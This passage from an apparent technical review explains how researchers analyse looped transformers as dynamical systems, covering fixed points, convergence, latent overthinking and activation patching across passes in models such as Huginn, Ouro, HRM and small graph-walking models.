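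It would be informative to replace one stored value with another in a pause model and test whether its answer changes as predicted. The sprint changed stored values but had no pause model, and Aswal and colleagues did not run this test on theirs. If the pause model's answers followed the replaced values as well as CODI's do, the scratchpad would be real but would not depend on recurrence.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that the latent tokens in Coconut and CODI may resemble words and numbers because both models learned from written solutions. A model that learned latent reasoning during pretraining, or from rewards for correct answers alone, would be under less pressure to store 30 and 40 in a form that the logit lens can read. Even with training on written solutions, latent tokens can be harder to read in larger models. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe moved from GPT-2, with 124 million parameters,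 to a Llama model about ten times larger, the share of Coconut's solutions that they could find and verify fell by up to 49 percentage points.

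## Following the state as a dynamical system

Lenses and probes can both fail when a model stores its intermediate results in an unfamiliar format. Researchers can still measure how the hidden state changes from pass to pass without decoding it. This approach examines where the state goes rather than which component produced the answer. Researchers can test whether the state settles, how quickly it does so, and whether a disturbance sends it somewhere else.

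A dynamical system is a rule that repeatedly turns a state into the next state. Looped models fit this description because weight tying makes the rule the same on every pass. An ordinary transformer applies a different rule at each layer, so there is no reason to expect a state that one layer leaves unchanged to stay unchanged at the next. Recurrence therefore makes dynamical systems analysis easier to apply.

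### Fixed points, cycles and disturbances

For a given prompt, each pass of Huginn takes the state from h to F(h, e), where e is the encoded prompt. A fixed point h* satisfies h* = F(h*, e), and it is an attractor if nearby states converge to it. A state can also keep moving without going far, as in a cycle, where it returns to the same point after a fixed number of passes. Papers on looped models use "orbit" more loosely, for any path that keeps circling.

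To find out whether a fixed point attracts, we add a small disturbance δ and run one pass:

F(h* + δ, e) ≈ h* + Jδ

Here J is the Jacobian at h*. After n passes, the disturbance is roughly Jⁿδ. Along an eigenvector of J, each pass multiplies the disturbance by its eigenvalue λ. The spectral radius ρ is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues. If ρ is below 1, every small disturbance eventually dies out. If it is above 1, at least one kind of disturbance grows. After ten passes, 0.1% of a disturbance remains at ρ = 0.5 (the value in the earlier scalar example), 35% at 0.9 and 90% at 0.99. Complex eigenvalues rotate the disturbance as well as scaling it, so the state spirals.

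The spectral radius describes long-run behavior, so it can be misleading for a model that runs only four passes. For example, a Jacobian with rows (0.5, 4) and (0, 0.5) has both eigenvalues equal to 0.5, yet a disturbance of size 1 in the second direction grows to about 4 after one pass, is still about 3 after three, and falls below its original size only on the sixth. *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers* (2026) notes that looped networks, even before training, depart substantially from the simple case in which such growth is impossible.

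*Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026), a tutorial on recurrent networks, lists three generic ways a fixed point can lose stability as a single parameter changes, each involving eigenvalues that reach an absolute value of 1. If an eigenvalue reaches +1, the fixed point typically merges with another and vanishes. If it reaches −1, the state starts to alternate between two points. If a complex pair reaches an absolute value of 1, the state starts to circle. *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers* found both the vanishing and the circling type in trained looped networks, and a simple measure of rotation at the resting state did not separate the two groups. Researchers therefore have to measure how the whole set of eigenvalues changes to identify the type.

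*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) analyzes a further problem with loops that lack input injection. If ρ is below 1, the state easily reaches a fixed point, but that point doesn't depend on the input. If ρ is above 1, the state practically never reaches one. If ρ is near 1, the state may approach so slowly that the model runs out of passes. The fixed points don't depend on the input because, without injection, every prompt goes through the same function F. The prompt affects only where the state starts, and hence at most which of several attractors it reaches. With injection, each prompt has its own function and can have its own fixed point.

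### The precedent in recurrent networks

Neuroscientists used this kind of analysis on small recurrent networks long before looped language models. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, searched a trained network for points where the state hardly moves. Adapted to passes, their method minimises

q(h) = ½ ‖F(h, e) − h‖²

from many starting states along the network's normal paths. Where q is zero, h is a fixed point, and where q is small, h is a slow point. Simply running a network forward finds only attractors. Minimising q also finds saddles, which attract the state in most directions and repel it in a few. Sussillo and Barak then computed the Jacobian at each point to see how the network behaves nearby. Their networks changed continuously in time, where stability requires eigenvalues with negative real parts, but they note that the method works equally well for separate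 steps.

In Sussillo and Barak's clearest example, a network of 1,000 units had to remember three bits. A brief pulse on one of three inputs set the matching bit to +1 or −1, and the other two bits had to stay the same. The search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of bits. Two had four unstable directions and no obvious use, and the remaining 16 were saddles with one unstable direction. To test what the saddles did, Sussillo and Barak varied the strength of a pulse that flips one bit. Stronger pulses took the state closer to a saddle, until a pulse was strong enough to move it across to the attractor for the new memory.

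Exact fixed points weren't always necessary. A network that had to output the average of its last two inputs stored them as a position on a two-dimensional sheet of slow points. Sussillo and Barak replaced the network with linear rules, one for each slow point, and the replacement stored new inputs almost correctly.

In both cases, Sussillo and Barak already knew what the network had to remember. They could interpret the eight attractors because three bits have eight combinations. They deliberately chose simple tasks and left open whether the method would work on harder ones. Language is much harder because nobody has a list of what a model needs to remember while it reads a word problem.

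### Three models settle and one drifts

Blayney and colleagues studied the states of four looped models: Huginn, Ouro-1.4B, a Llama model converted by McLeish and colleagues, and Parcae, a family with a prelude, a coda and input injection. They used 256 test examples from GSM8K, and each input contained both the question and its full reference solution. The results therefore describe models reading worked solutions rather than solving problems without writing out the steps.

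They ran every model for 128 passes and measured how far each layer's output on pass r was from its output on the last pass:

distance = ‖h_{ℓ,r} − h_{ℓ,128}‖

This distance must be zero at pass 128 for any model, so the test is how early it becomes small. It fell quickly and stayed low in Huginn, the converted Llama and Parcae, but Ouro's state kept drifting. The test puts Ouro at a disadvantage because it trained with four passes, while Huginn and the converted Llama trained with an average of 32.

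Small steps don't prove that a state has settled. Ouro's steps also shrank to a low level in these runs, but it never reached a fixed point. Steps of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on keep shrinking too, yet their sum grows without limit. This matters when comparing studies, because Olszowiec and colleagues count a token as settled if its late steps are less than a quarter of the size of its early ones. By that standard, 98 to 100% of tokens settle in the models with injection, 10 to 19% in Ouro-1.4B, and 93 to 96% in the larger Ouro-2.6B. The result for Ouro-2.6B shows that it slows down over six passes, but doesn't establish that it has a fixed point.

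The prediction can also change before the state settles. In Huginn, nearly all the states settled, but the top token changed 1.4 to 1.7 times per position, more than in any other model.

Olszowiec and colleagues tested attraction more directly by adding random noise to the starting state at the last position of the prompt. In the models with injection, noise 50 times the size of the state barely changed the rates of broken text and refusals. Ouro, which has no injection, was much more sensitive. With noise twice the size of the state, Ouro-1.4B still wrote fluently but refused 25% of unsafe requests instead of 73%. With noise four times the size of the state, Ouro's output collapsed into broken or unrelated text. The comparison is uneven, because the noise damages part of Ouro's only copy of the prompt, whereas Huginn normally starts from noise. The test confirms that injection lets a model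 recover from a bad starting state, but it does not show that Ouro would be as sensitive to damage that left the prompt intact.

### A separate resting place for each layer

If the state after a whole pass stops changing, the states between the layers stop changing too, but not at the same point. Blayney and colleagues prove this by shifting the starting layer. Suppose a group has four layers and X is a fixed point of the whole group:

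B₄(B₃(B₂(B₁(X)))) = X

Now apply B₁ to both sides and write Y for B₁(X):

B₁(B₄(B₃(B₂(Y)))) = Y

So Y is a fixed point of the same loop started one layer later, and repeating the step gives a fixed point for every layer. For example, suppose one layer adds 3 to a number and the next halves the result. The state after each full pass settles at 3, but the state between the two layers settles at 6. Measurements taken after every layer therefore alternate between 6 and 3, even though the state is the same at the end of each pass. This is why Huginn can converge even though the readings that Lu and colleagues took with the logit lens rose and fell once per pass.

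Attention has to settle along with the state, because the weights that compute it are the same on every pass. Let Aₜ be a head's attention pattern on pass t and Xₜ the state it reads. Blayney and colleagues show that

‖Aₜ − Aₜ₋₁‖ ≤ (Bκ/√d) ‖Xₜ − Xₜ₋₁‖

where B is an upper limit on the size of the head's inputs, κ measures the size of its query and key weights, and d is its dimension. As the change in the state approaches zero, so does the change in the pattern. If κ is large, however, a small movement of the state could still change the pattern considerably.

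Over the first eight passes, each layer's attention in all four models most resembled its own attention on other passes, though Ouro's patterns changed at greater depths. Olszowiec and colleagues examined individual heads in the last looped layer and found that they kept distinct roles in all eight of their models. These results suggest that a description of where a head attends on one pass will often hold for another. They don't show that the head moves the same information each time, since the content at those positions may have changed.

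### Each pass as a small feed-forward model

Ordinary transformers tend to work in stages. Early layers spread information between positions, middle layers build representations useful for classification, and late layers turn them into a prediction. Blayney and colleagues tested whether a looped model goes through these stages once over all its passes or repeats them on each pass.

For the first stage, they measured how widely each layer spreads its attention, from 0 (all on one position) to 1 (evenly over all available positions). They then correlated the profile of a single pass, including any prelude and coda, with that of a comparable ordinary model.

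| Looped model | Ordinary model compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Converted Llama | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.89 |
| Parcae 770M | Parcae trained with one pass | 0.81 |
| Ouro-1.4B | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.47 |
| Huginn | Llama 3.2 1B | −0.24 |

The high value for the converted Llama is unsurprising, because McLeish and colleagues built it from Llama 3.2 1B. Parcae is better evidence that looped models develop repeated stages by themselves. Ouro develops them to a lesser extent, and Huginn doesn't match any ordinary model the researchers tried. They attribute Huginn's mismatch to its normalisation after every sublayer, which prevents the very large activations that seem to drive the stages in other models. When they removed the source of those activations from the converted Llama, its stages stopped resembling the original's.

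In each of Ouro's later passes, the logit lens becomes less accurate in the early layers and recovers towards the end, as if the model first had to undo the previous pass's prediction. This fits the break that Wang and Reid found between Ouro's passes. In Huginn, by contrast, probes for the correct answer to science questions improved over roughly the first ten passes and then levelled off.

Repeated stages are consistent with passes refining one guess, since each pass processes the whole state again. But a model that took a different reasoning step on every pass could show the same stages, because how widely a layer spreads its attention is weak evidence of what it calculates.

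### What the spectral radii cover

To explain why injection stabilises a loop, Blayney and colleagues split the update into a linear part and everything else:

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B e + R(xₜ, e)

Here A determines how much of the old state carries over directly, B e is the prompt's contribution, and R is the nonlinear contribution of the attention and MLP layers. Without injection, A is the identity matrix, so its spectral radius is 1. Injection uses a learned matrix to mix the old state with the prompt, and standard starting values for that matrix make the spectral radius of A less than 1.

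| Model | Spectral radius of A | Does the split describe the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 0.24 | No |
| Converted TinyLlama | 0.45 | Yes |
| Converted Llama | 0.48 | Yes |
| Converted OLMo-2 | 0.52 | Yes |
| Parcae | Below 1 by design | Yes |
| Ouro | None reported | No |

Huginn and Ouro normalise the state inside the loop, so the equation doesn't hold for them, and Huginn's 0.24 isn't evidence about its stability. Even for the other models, stability depends on the radius of the full Jacobian J, which includes the derivative of R as well as A. In one dimension, if A is 0.5 and R has a slope of 0.7 at the fixed point, the total is 1.2 and the point repels. If A is 1 and R has a slope of −0.3, the total is 0.7 and the point attracts. The values in the table are compatible with the convergence the researchers observed, but they don't prove it or give its speed.

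Blayney and colleagues provide more convincing evidence from a controlled experiment. They trained versions of a small Parcae model in which a single number between 0.25 and 1 replaced A, using at most 16 passes in training and up to 128 in testing. With the number set to 1, the state kept growing, predictions got worse beyond 16 passes, and the stages drifted. With it set to 0.25, the stages stayed as they were on pass 16. This shows that the carry-over affects whether a model can safely run for more passes than it did in training.

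The size of the state is a much poorer warning sign. Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models*, removed the normalisation between Ouro's passes but kept it before the final prediction. On a balanced yes-or-no task, the accuracy of Ouro-2.6B fell to zero by the fourth pass, while the unmodified model got 64%. Accuracy could fall below chance because the top token was no longer one of the two permitted answers. Yet in both Ouro models, the state never grew to more than about twice its size after one pass. Small models trained from the start without this normalisation did at least as well as models trained with it, so the failure was caused by the sudden mismatch with training rather than by the missing normalisation itself.

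### Orbits, sliders and slow tokens

Some token states in Huginn keep moving instead of settling. Geiping and colleagues plotted the states' paths along the six directions of greatest variation, two at a time. Many went straight to a fixed point. The state for "3" in a word problem about a three-egg omelette orbited in all three plots, and the state for "wrong" in another prompt drifted steadily in one direction, a pattern they call a slider. Each pattern recurred when they initialized the states with different noise.

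Geiping and colleagues suggest that orbits could help with arithmetic, as periodic patterns do in some ordinary transformers, and that the model could use a slider to count passes. Neither suggestion has much support. Orbits also appeared on words unrelated to arithmetic, such as "makes", and they did not disrupt an orbit or a slider to see what the model could no longer do.

Blayney and colleagues later measured how common these paths are across the GSM8K test set. Without a system prompt, only 0.02% of Huginn's tokens failed to approach a fixed point. With the long system prompt used for the original orbit plots, the share rose to 0.14%, and 2.8% of examples contained at least one such token. Padding of the same length raised the share only to 0.05%, so the prompt's content seems to matter too. These figures depend on thresholds that the researchers set by eye. They counted a token as reaching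 a fixed point if its state had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 to its final value on at least 90% of passes. That allows an angle of about 18 degrees, so a small orbit could count as a fixed point. Large orbits are clearly rare, so they can't be the usual way Huginn does arithmetic on this test set.

Differences in convergence speed are much more common. Geiping and colleagues found slow convergence on the key words of a question and at the start of the response, and even three identical dots in a row converged differently. When they ended the passes for each token once its predicted probabilities had almost stopped changing, questions about moral scenarios took an average of 3.5 more passes than high-school mathematics. Slow convergence may reflect several plausible next words rather than a difficult calculation. In all of their models, Olszowiec and colleagues found almost no difference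 between the easiest and hardest levels of a mathematics benchmark in the share of tokens that settled or in how often the top token changed.

Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, studied the path of the state through a GPT-2-sized model with three separate loops. Within a loop, the steps shrank over the first 5 to 10 passes, and the angle between successive steps settled at roughly 50 to 60 degrees, so the path curved. Moves from one loop to the next were much larger than the average step inside a loop. They conclude that loops make fine adjustments while the sequence of different layers makes the larger changes. Part of that contrast comes from the measure, because the many small late steps lower the average, which makes any move between loops look large.

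Pappone and colleagues also used the geometry to decide when to stop. Their rule ends a loop when two successive steps are nearly the same in both length and direction. Loosening the threshold cut the time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds, with almost no loss in prediction quality. Meeting the rule doesn't prove that a state has settled, because a state moving in a straight line at constant speed would also meet it. They describe their evidence as observational, not mechanistic.

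### Correct results that later passes overwrite

More passes can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026) call this latent overthinking in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*. They studied the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a looped network with 7 million parameters that solves puzzles and doesn't write text. TRM solved 62.2% of very hard Sudokus after 18 updates of its state but only 58.1% after 72.

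Sudoku lets researchers check each cell separately, which shows that TRM lost more correct answers than its overall scores suggest. Of the cells that TRM had right after 36 updates, 20.9% became wrong at least once over the next 36. TRM changed 77 cell predictions per puzzle in that period but ended with slightly more errors.

Within five updates of TRM solving a puzzle, the state's movement per update fell to 3% of its size, so stopping the analysis at the fifth update would have wrongly suggested a fixed point at the correct answer. The movement then rose again to 10% and stayed there. TRM began to lose solutions after nine updates, and after 36 it had lost 19.7% of them.

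Li and colleagues changed how one update feeds the next. If zₜ is the state that the network proposes, their model, InfiLoop, moves only part of the way towards it:

hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + γₜ(zₜ − hₜ₋₁)

The fraction γₜ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on learned scores for the new proposal and the earlier ones. An ordinary loop always has γₜ = 1. InfiLoop reached 90.9% in the same comparison, and its movement after solving a puzzle fell to 0.3%. It kept every solution for at least 36 more updates. A small movement can occur either because the network proposes the state it already has or because it proposes something else and γₜ is small. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring zₜ as well as hₜ.

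Some language models show similar losses. *Rectifying Latent Dynamics inside Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a large first update followed by a persistent drift, during which wrong answers stay wrong and some correct ones become wrong. In the test on prompt tokens by Olszowiec and colleagues, the later passes of the reasoning-tuned Ouro-1.4B changed more first guesses from right to wrong (9.1%) than from wrong to right (7.0%). Huginn's accuracy rose and then levelled off over its 16 passes.

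### False fixed points in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

A state can also settle on a wrong answer. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, studied the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), the larger puzzle solver that TRM simplifies. HRM's training method assumes that a correct solution is a fixed point, which justifies a shortcut in calculating gradients. On Sudokus as hard as the training puzzles, the assumption held, and HRM kept any solution it found. On puzzles with only one row or one cell missing, it stayed stable about 75% of the time and sometimes failed to fill in a single missing cell. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training data removed these failures, so the fixed points depended on the training problems as well as the architecture.

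HRM's error fell smoothly with each update when averaged over many hard puzzles. In individual puzzles, it usually stayed level for a long time and then dropped to zero almost at once. The average looked smooth because these drops happened at different times. Any study that averages states over prompts could hide sudden changes in the same way.

Ren and Liu sorted the paths into four types: those that reached the solution quickly, those that lingered near one point and then jumped to the solution, those that wandered without settling, and those that settled at a fixed point with a wrong answer. To see how the lingering happened, they started the state at many points on a plane containing both a correct and a false fixed point. States that started nearer the correct one reached it in one or two updates, while those that started nearer the false one stayed there for many updates or permanently.

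They then gave the false fixed points a meaning. Sudoku forbids repeated digits, so they counted the repeats in each proposed solution:

E = Σ max(0, count − 1)

The sum covers every digit in every row, column and box. A row with two 5s adds 1, and a row with three adds 2. On the plane Ren and Liu examined, the false fixed point sat in a shallow dip in E. Moving from there towards the correct solution first increased the number of conflicts slightly and then reduced it to zero. This suggests that HRM gets stuck because small changes to a nearly valid grid increase E. However, they caution that HRM may not be minimising E.

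They conclude that HRM guesses rather than reasons. To support this, they ran the model on versions of each puzzle with the digits swapped, added earlier training checkpoints and the partly solved training puzzles, and took a majority vote. Accuracy rose from 55.0% to 96.9%. But voting helps any system whose mistakes differ between attempts, including one that reasons imperfectly. The long plateaus don't prove guessing either, because the state could be making progress that doesn't yet appear in the decoded grid. The evidence for competing fixed points is stronger than the evidence for guessing.

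### Giving the geometry a meaning

The conflict count worked because Sudoku's rules apply to any grid, solved or not. Without such a reference, the same path can fit several explanations. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse in Looped Transformers* (2026) distinguishes three reasons for a wrong answer after many passes. The model may never have computed the right answer, it may have computed it and lost it, or it may still hold it in a form that later computation can't use. In one set of models, accuracy fell from 100% at the trained number of passes to 22.3% after 64, but the accuracy curve alone doesn't show whether the information left in the state was usable.

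The paper solves this by using tasks with a simulator that gives the correct state and output at every position, even after a researcher changes the state. Suppose a model tracks whether a list contains an odd or even number of ones. If we change its stored result from odd to even halfway through, the simulator gives exactly one correct answer for every later position. We can then check whether the model continues correctly from the changed state, which is a much stricter test than checking whether the output changes at all.

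Ordinary language has no simulator, but some parts of it, such as word problems, come close to having one. In a model with injection, changing one number in a word problem changes F and therefore moves the fixed point. Researchers could measure that movement with Merin's matched prompts, which differ in a single digit. If the fixed point moved in a consistent direction whenever an intermediate result changed, and pushing the state in that direction produced the answer that arithmetic predicts, researchers could interpret the direction as representing that result.

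Eigenvectors of the full Jacobian could narrow the search. Ouro has to keep stored results in directions that shrink slowly, so the eigenvectors to check are those with eigenvalues close to 1. The matrix is very large because attention connects all the positions, but standard methods can find its largest eigenvalues by repeatedly applying the Jacobian to a vector, without writing the matrix out.

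The fixed point holds limited information about how the model reached it, because different calculations could end at the same point. Any evidence of separate reasoning steps has to come from the passes before the state settles, where the linear approximation around the fixed point is least reliable.

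## Intervening on single passes

Any separate reasoning steps must happen before the state settles, so researchers look for them by intervening on the early passes. They can use activation patching if they choose a pass as well as a location in the network for each patch. On small tasks where every intermediate result is known, researchers can work out in advance which answer a patch should produce.

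### Four ways to move a state

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, write a patch on a looped model as

h(b, j, t, s) ← h(b′, j′, t′, s)

The left side is an activation in the receiving run, and the right side is the donor activation that replaces it. The index b is the example, j the token position, t the pass, and s the place within the shared layers, such as the input to the first layer. Each swap changes a different index, and a researcher can apply it on one pass only or continue it on all later passes.

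| Swap | Index that changes | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Between passes | t | Does a token's state change its role during the run? |
| Between examples | b | Do later passes use the value in this state? |
| Between positions | j | Does a result still work in another place? |

Liang and colleagues used all of these on small three-layer models that follow chains of relations. The input names a starting entity e₀ and relations r₁, r₂ and so on. Each relation leads from one entity to the next, so eₖ = rₖ(eₖ₋₁), and training scores only the last entity. No training chain had more than 11 relations. One model adds the input back in on every pass, which makes it a re-read loop in Olszowiec and colleagues' terms. The other receives the input only at the start, which makes it a carry loop.

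The re-read model keeps the current entity at a marker at the end of the input, and each pass applies the next relation to it. To test this, Liang and colleagues replaced the marker's state in one example with its state from another, the donor. If the explanation is right, the model should apply the original example's next relation to the donor's entity. It did so in 100% of cases at the fifth relation and in 95.2% at the fourteenth, which is beyond the length of any training chain. In these tests, it never produced the entity that would have come next without the swap.

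Swapping states between passes showed how the model tracks which relation to apply next. Counting from 0, pass 5 normally applies r₆ to e₅. When Liang and colleagues replaced the state at r₆'s token with the same token's state from a later pass, attention moved on to r₇, and the model produced r₇(e₅) in all 58 cases they could score. Giving r₅'s token its state from one pass earlier made the model apply r₅ again, also in all 58 cases. The state at each relation therefore includes a marker of whether the model has already used it. They estimated this marker as the average difference between unused and used states. Inserting used states cut accuracy on the correct next entity to 9.4%, and adding the difference back restored it to 100%. Adding a random vector of the same length had no effect.

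The same kind of swap can locate a failure. On inputs of 30 tokens, the re-read model got 5.5% of the later steps right. Liang and colleagues then gave the marker its state from a 20-token version of the same chain, but left the relations with their states from the longer run. Accuracy rose to 83.6%, so the fault was mainly in the stored entity.

The carry model instead stores each entity at the position of the relation that produced it. In this model, Liang and colleagues patched the state at the fifth relation on every pass from pass 2 to the end, using the state from a donor chain with a different start but the same relations. The final answer matched the donor chain's in 73.4% of cases and stayed the same in 12.5%. Patching every pass avoids the decay that can hide the effect of a single-pass patch, but makes it impossible to tell which pass used the state.

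In a swap between positions, Liang and colleagues copied the state for e₂ to position 12 and held it there for one pass. Position 13 then favoured r₁₃(e₂) over r₃(e₂), the entity that follows e₂ in the original chain, so the model applied whichever relation came next. This worked only with a recently computed state. Five passes later, the logit lens still gave e₂ as the top choice in 96.9% of cases, but the score for the correct next entity had fallen from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding the average difference between fresh and old states raised the score to 0.698. A result can therefore stay readable after the model can no longer use it, so a readout needs to be checked with a matching intervention on the same pass.

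### The predicted answer as the test

A patch can change an answer just by damaging the run. Liang and colleagues measured this damage in the carry model at position 12. Without a patch, the correct next entity had a probability of 0.745. Patching from a donor with a different entity reduced this to 0.038, but patching from a donor that reached the same entity by a different route still reduced it to 0.344. More than half of the fall therefore occurred even when the entity stayed the same. Better evidence that the patch does more than damage the run is that, when the donor had a different entity, the entity predicted by the donor's chain became the top choice in 56% of cases.

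Replacing less of the state reduces this damage. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, studied a model that stores the links between entities in its weights, so the prompt gives only the start and the relations. They trained a probe to identify the current entity and replaced only the part of the state in the directions it reads:

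h_new = h − Ph + Ph_donor

where P keeps the part of a state in those directions. On chains of ten relations, a change at one position redirected the following entities within one further pass and also changed the final answer. When the donor had reached the same entity by a different relation and had the same relations still to follow, the original answer survived in over 99.5% of cases. Massoli and colleagues also replaced random parts of the state as a control. This makes a good case that the model uses the entity itself, though the patching results come from one small model trained for the task.

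Swapping one intermediate value for another should sometimes leave the answer unchanged. Suppose a task multiplies a number by 10, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. Both 3 and 8 give 31, so a model can treat them as the same value without making a mistake. Researchers therefore need donors that lead to a different final answer. On tasks that let a model merge values this way, Liang and colleagues often found correct answers without a full set of readable intermediate values.

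### Making frozen layers take one step or two

Wu and colleagues used interventions to test what determines how far a pass advances. Each input lists the links of a ten-node graph, where every node leads to exactly one node, and asks which node is eight steps from a given start. Their models run two layers for six or eight passes and were trained only on their last prediction. After each pass, the researchers applied the model's output layer and recorded the node it predicted most often. The table shows how many nodes that prediction advanced in three models.

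| Model | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Pass 5 | Pass 6 | Pass 7 | Pass 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight passes, model A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eight passes, model B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Six passes | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – |

Five of the twelve eight-pass models advanced one node at a time throughout. A zero means only that the prediction did not move, but the state may still have changed. The figures summarise thousands of cases, so individual runs may have followed other patterns.

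Since only the entering state differs between passes, Wu and colleagues tested whether they could control the size of the step by freezing the model and training a linear map J to change the state before a pass:

hₜ₊₁ = F(J(hₜ))

J(h) = h(D + AB) + b

D is a diagonal matrix, AB is a matrix of rank 48, and b is a constant vector. J changes each token's state separately, so it can't look up a link at another position. The model first ran its usual six passes to reach the eight-step answer. Wu and colleagues then applied J and ran one more frozen pass. One map, trained to make that pass advance one node, succeeded on 99.6% of unseen cases, compared with 48.2% without a map. A second map, trained to make the pass advance two nodes, succeeded on 98.2%.

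J has about 25,000 parameters, so it could in principle have done some of the computation itself. A control in a two-pass version of the test makes this unlikely. Reading the answer straight after the second map, before the frozen layers ran, gave the right node in less than 1% of cases.

Control weakened quickly when Wu and colleagues applied the maps before several extra passes in a row. The table gives the percentage of correct nodes after each number of passes, on a slightly different set of test cases.

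| Maps | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes | 4 passes | 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step each time | 99.6 | 93.6 | 57.9 | 20.5 | 9.7 |
| Two steps each time | 98.0 | 68.1 | 23.4 | 10.8 | 10.6 |
| A mixture | 99.0 | 78.9 | 39.7 | 12.3 | 10.1 |

Guessing among ten nodes would give about 10%, so no control remained after eight passes. Wu and colleagues had trained each map for a single extra pass, and repeated use may have gradually produced states that the map couldn't handle. On other models, training maps for repeated use helped, but only within the range of passes used in training. On one set of graphs, accuracy was 97.4% on passes 9 to 16 and 35.1% on passes 17 to 32.

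How well a map works when repeated also seems to depend on how many nodes the model normally advances per pass. Three other six-pass models normally advanced two nodes per pass until they reached the answer. In these models, applying the two-step map twice worked in 85 to 98% of cases, while applying the one-step map twice worked in only 18 to 23%.

Training experiments point the same way. Wu and colleagues trained five pairs of eight-pass models. They scored one model in each pair only on its last prediction and gave the other a target for every pass, so that it learned to advance one node at a time. One-step maps reached 100% in the models with a target for every pass and 66.5% in the others, while two-step maps reached 13.2% and 50.5%, respectively. Wu and colleagues conclude that J selects computations the frozen layers have already learned. The results fit this conclusion, but the researchers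 tried only one kind of map and one way of fitting it, so a low score doesn't prove that the layers can't take the step.

### Where attention looks and what it reads

To find out how the changed state affects the next pass, Wu and colleagues split an attention head's output, αV, into its two factors. The attention pattern α sets how much weight the head gives each position, and the values V are the content it reads there. Patching α alone therefore changes the weights but leaves the values unchanged.

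In the test, run 1 is at node C, which leads to D. Run 2 is at node A, which leads to B, and its graph also contains a link from C to E. Copying the head's attention pattern from run 1 into run 2 should make the head retrieve E, because C leads to E in run 2's graph. Copying the head's whole output should bring over D instead.

| Patch from run 1 into run 2 | Head output | Predicted answer | Graph models | Ouro |
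|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern only | α₁V₂ | E | 77.8% | 71.1% |
| Whole output | α₁V₁ | D | 80.9% | 93.8% |

E is not the answer to either original run, so neither general damage nor a copied answer explains it.

For the Ouro column, Wu and colleagues used Ouro-2.6B and a text version of the task. Ten sentences state who passes a letter to whom, and the model has to name who holds it after a given number of steps. They fine-tuned the model on questions of one to four steps, froze it, and then trained a map on questions of one to eight steps, applying it before passes 2, 3 and 4. Of 256 eight-step questions, the model got none right without the map and 251 right with it.

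They then ran the model without the map and copied in only the attention patterns of 16 heads on the fourth pass from the run with the map. This gave 248 correct answers. The reverse patch reduced the score with the map from 251 to zero. The score was also zero when they copied the values instead, used patterns from the second pass or from an unrelated graph, or chose 16 other heads in the same layers.

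This is unusually specific evidence from a pretrained language model, but it mostly concerns the end of the computation. By the fourth pass, the run with the map may already have computed who holds the letter after seven steps. Its attention pattern would then point to the sentence describing the eighth step, and copying that pattern would direct the other run to the answer. The patch shows that these heads determine what the model reads on the last pass, but not how the earlier passes located that sentence. The result also comes from only one fine-tuned model and one map.

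In the small graph models, the second layer's attention patterns accounted for a large part of the effect, but not all of it. Wu and colleagues ran the same input with the one-step map and with the two-step map, then swapped these patterns between the runs. With the two-step patterns, the one-step run gave the two-step answer in 65.9% of cases. The reverse swap produced the one-step answer in 78.5% of cases.

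### A staircase of steps

*Inside the Loop* looks for an algorithm that spans all the passes. Sesodia and colleagues gave their models 16 nodes linked in a single cycle, with the links in shuffled order, and asked which node lies H steps from a given start. They trained looped models with different numbers of layers and passes, without scoring any intermediate node. For three of these designs, each with 32 virtual layers, they trained probes to identify each node on the route.

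On problems with eight steps, most of the models examined reached the nodes in order, so a plot of steps against passes looks like a staircase.

| Layers in the loop | Passes | Typical progress on an eight-step question |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | About one step per pass, finished by pass 12 |
| 4 | 8 | About one step per pass, with a slow start and a later double step |
| 8 | 4 | Several steps per pass |

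The 16-pass model followed the forward route even when the backward route was shorter. The answer to a twelve-step question can also be reached in four steps backwards, but the probes found all twelve forward nodes clearly and the nodes on the backward route only weakly.

Depth alone did not produce the staircase. An ordinary model with 32 different layers could also learn the task at a lower learning rate. On four-step questions, it usually showed no intermediate node until about layer 25, and then nearly all of them within a few layers. But when Sesodia and colleagues also scored its predictions at layers 8, 16 and 24, it developed an uneven staircase. Looping therefore encourages step-by-step progress, but it isn't the only way to get it.

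To test whether the model uses these states, Sesodia and colleagues took a donor prompt with the same cycle but a different start. After a chosen pass, they copied the donor's states into the receiving run at two positions, the last one before the answer and the answer's first digit. The receiving run should then finish the donor's route. In two of the three main runs of an eight-pass model with six steps to take, patching after the second pass changed every answer to the donor's. In the third, patching after the sixth pass did so. The early patches are more informative because a late one may copy a finished answer.

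A harder version of the test moves the copied state into a prompt with a different cycle. If the state holds only the current node, the model should continue from that node along the new links. Only one of five eight-pass models did this above chance, in at most 19% of cases. The state may identify a node by its link's position in the prompt, which would make it useless in another prompt, or it may contain more of the donor's route than the current node. The first test shows that the model depends on these states, but it remains unclear what they represent.

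The staircase also isn't necessary for a correct answer. One 16-pass model answered 99% of eight-step questions correctly, although the probes never found steps 2 to 7. The logit lens was even less reliable than the probes. It showed the route step by step in only one model for each number of passes.

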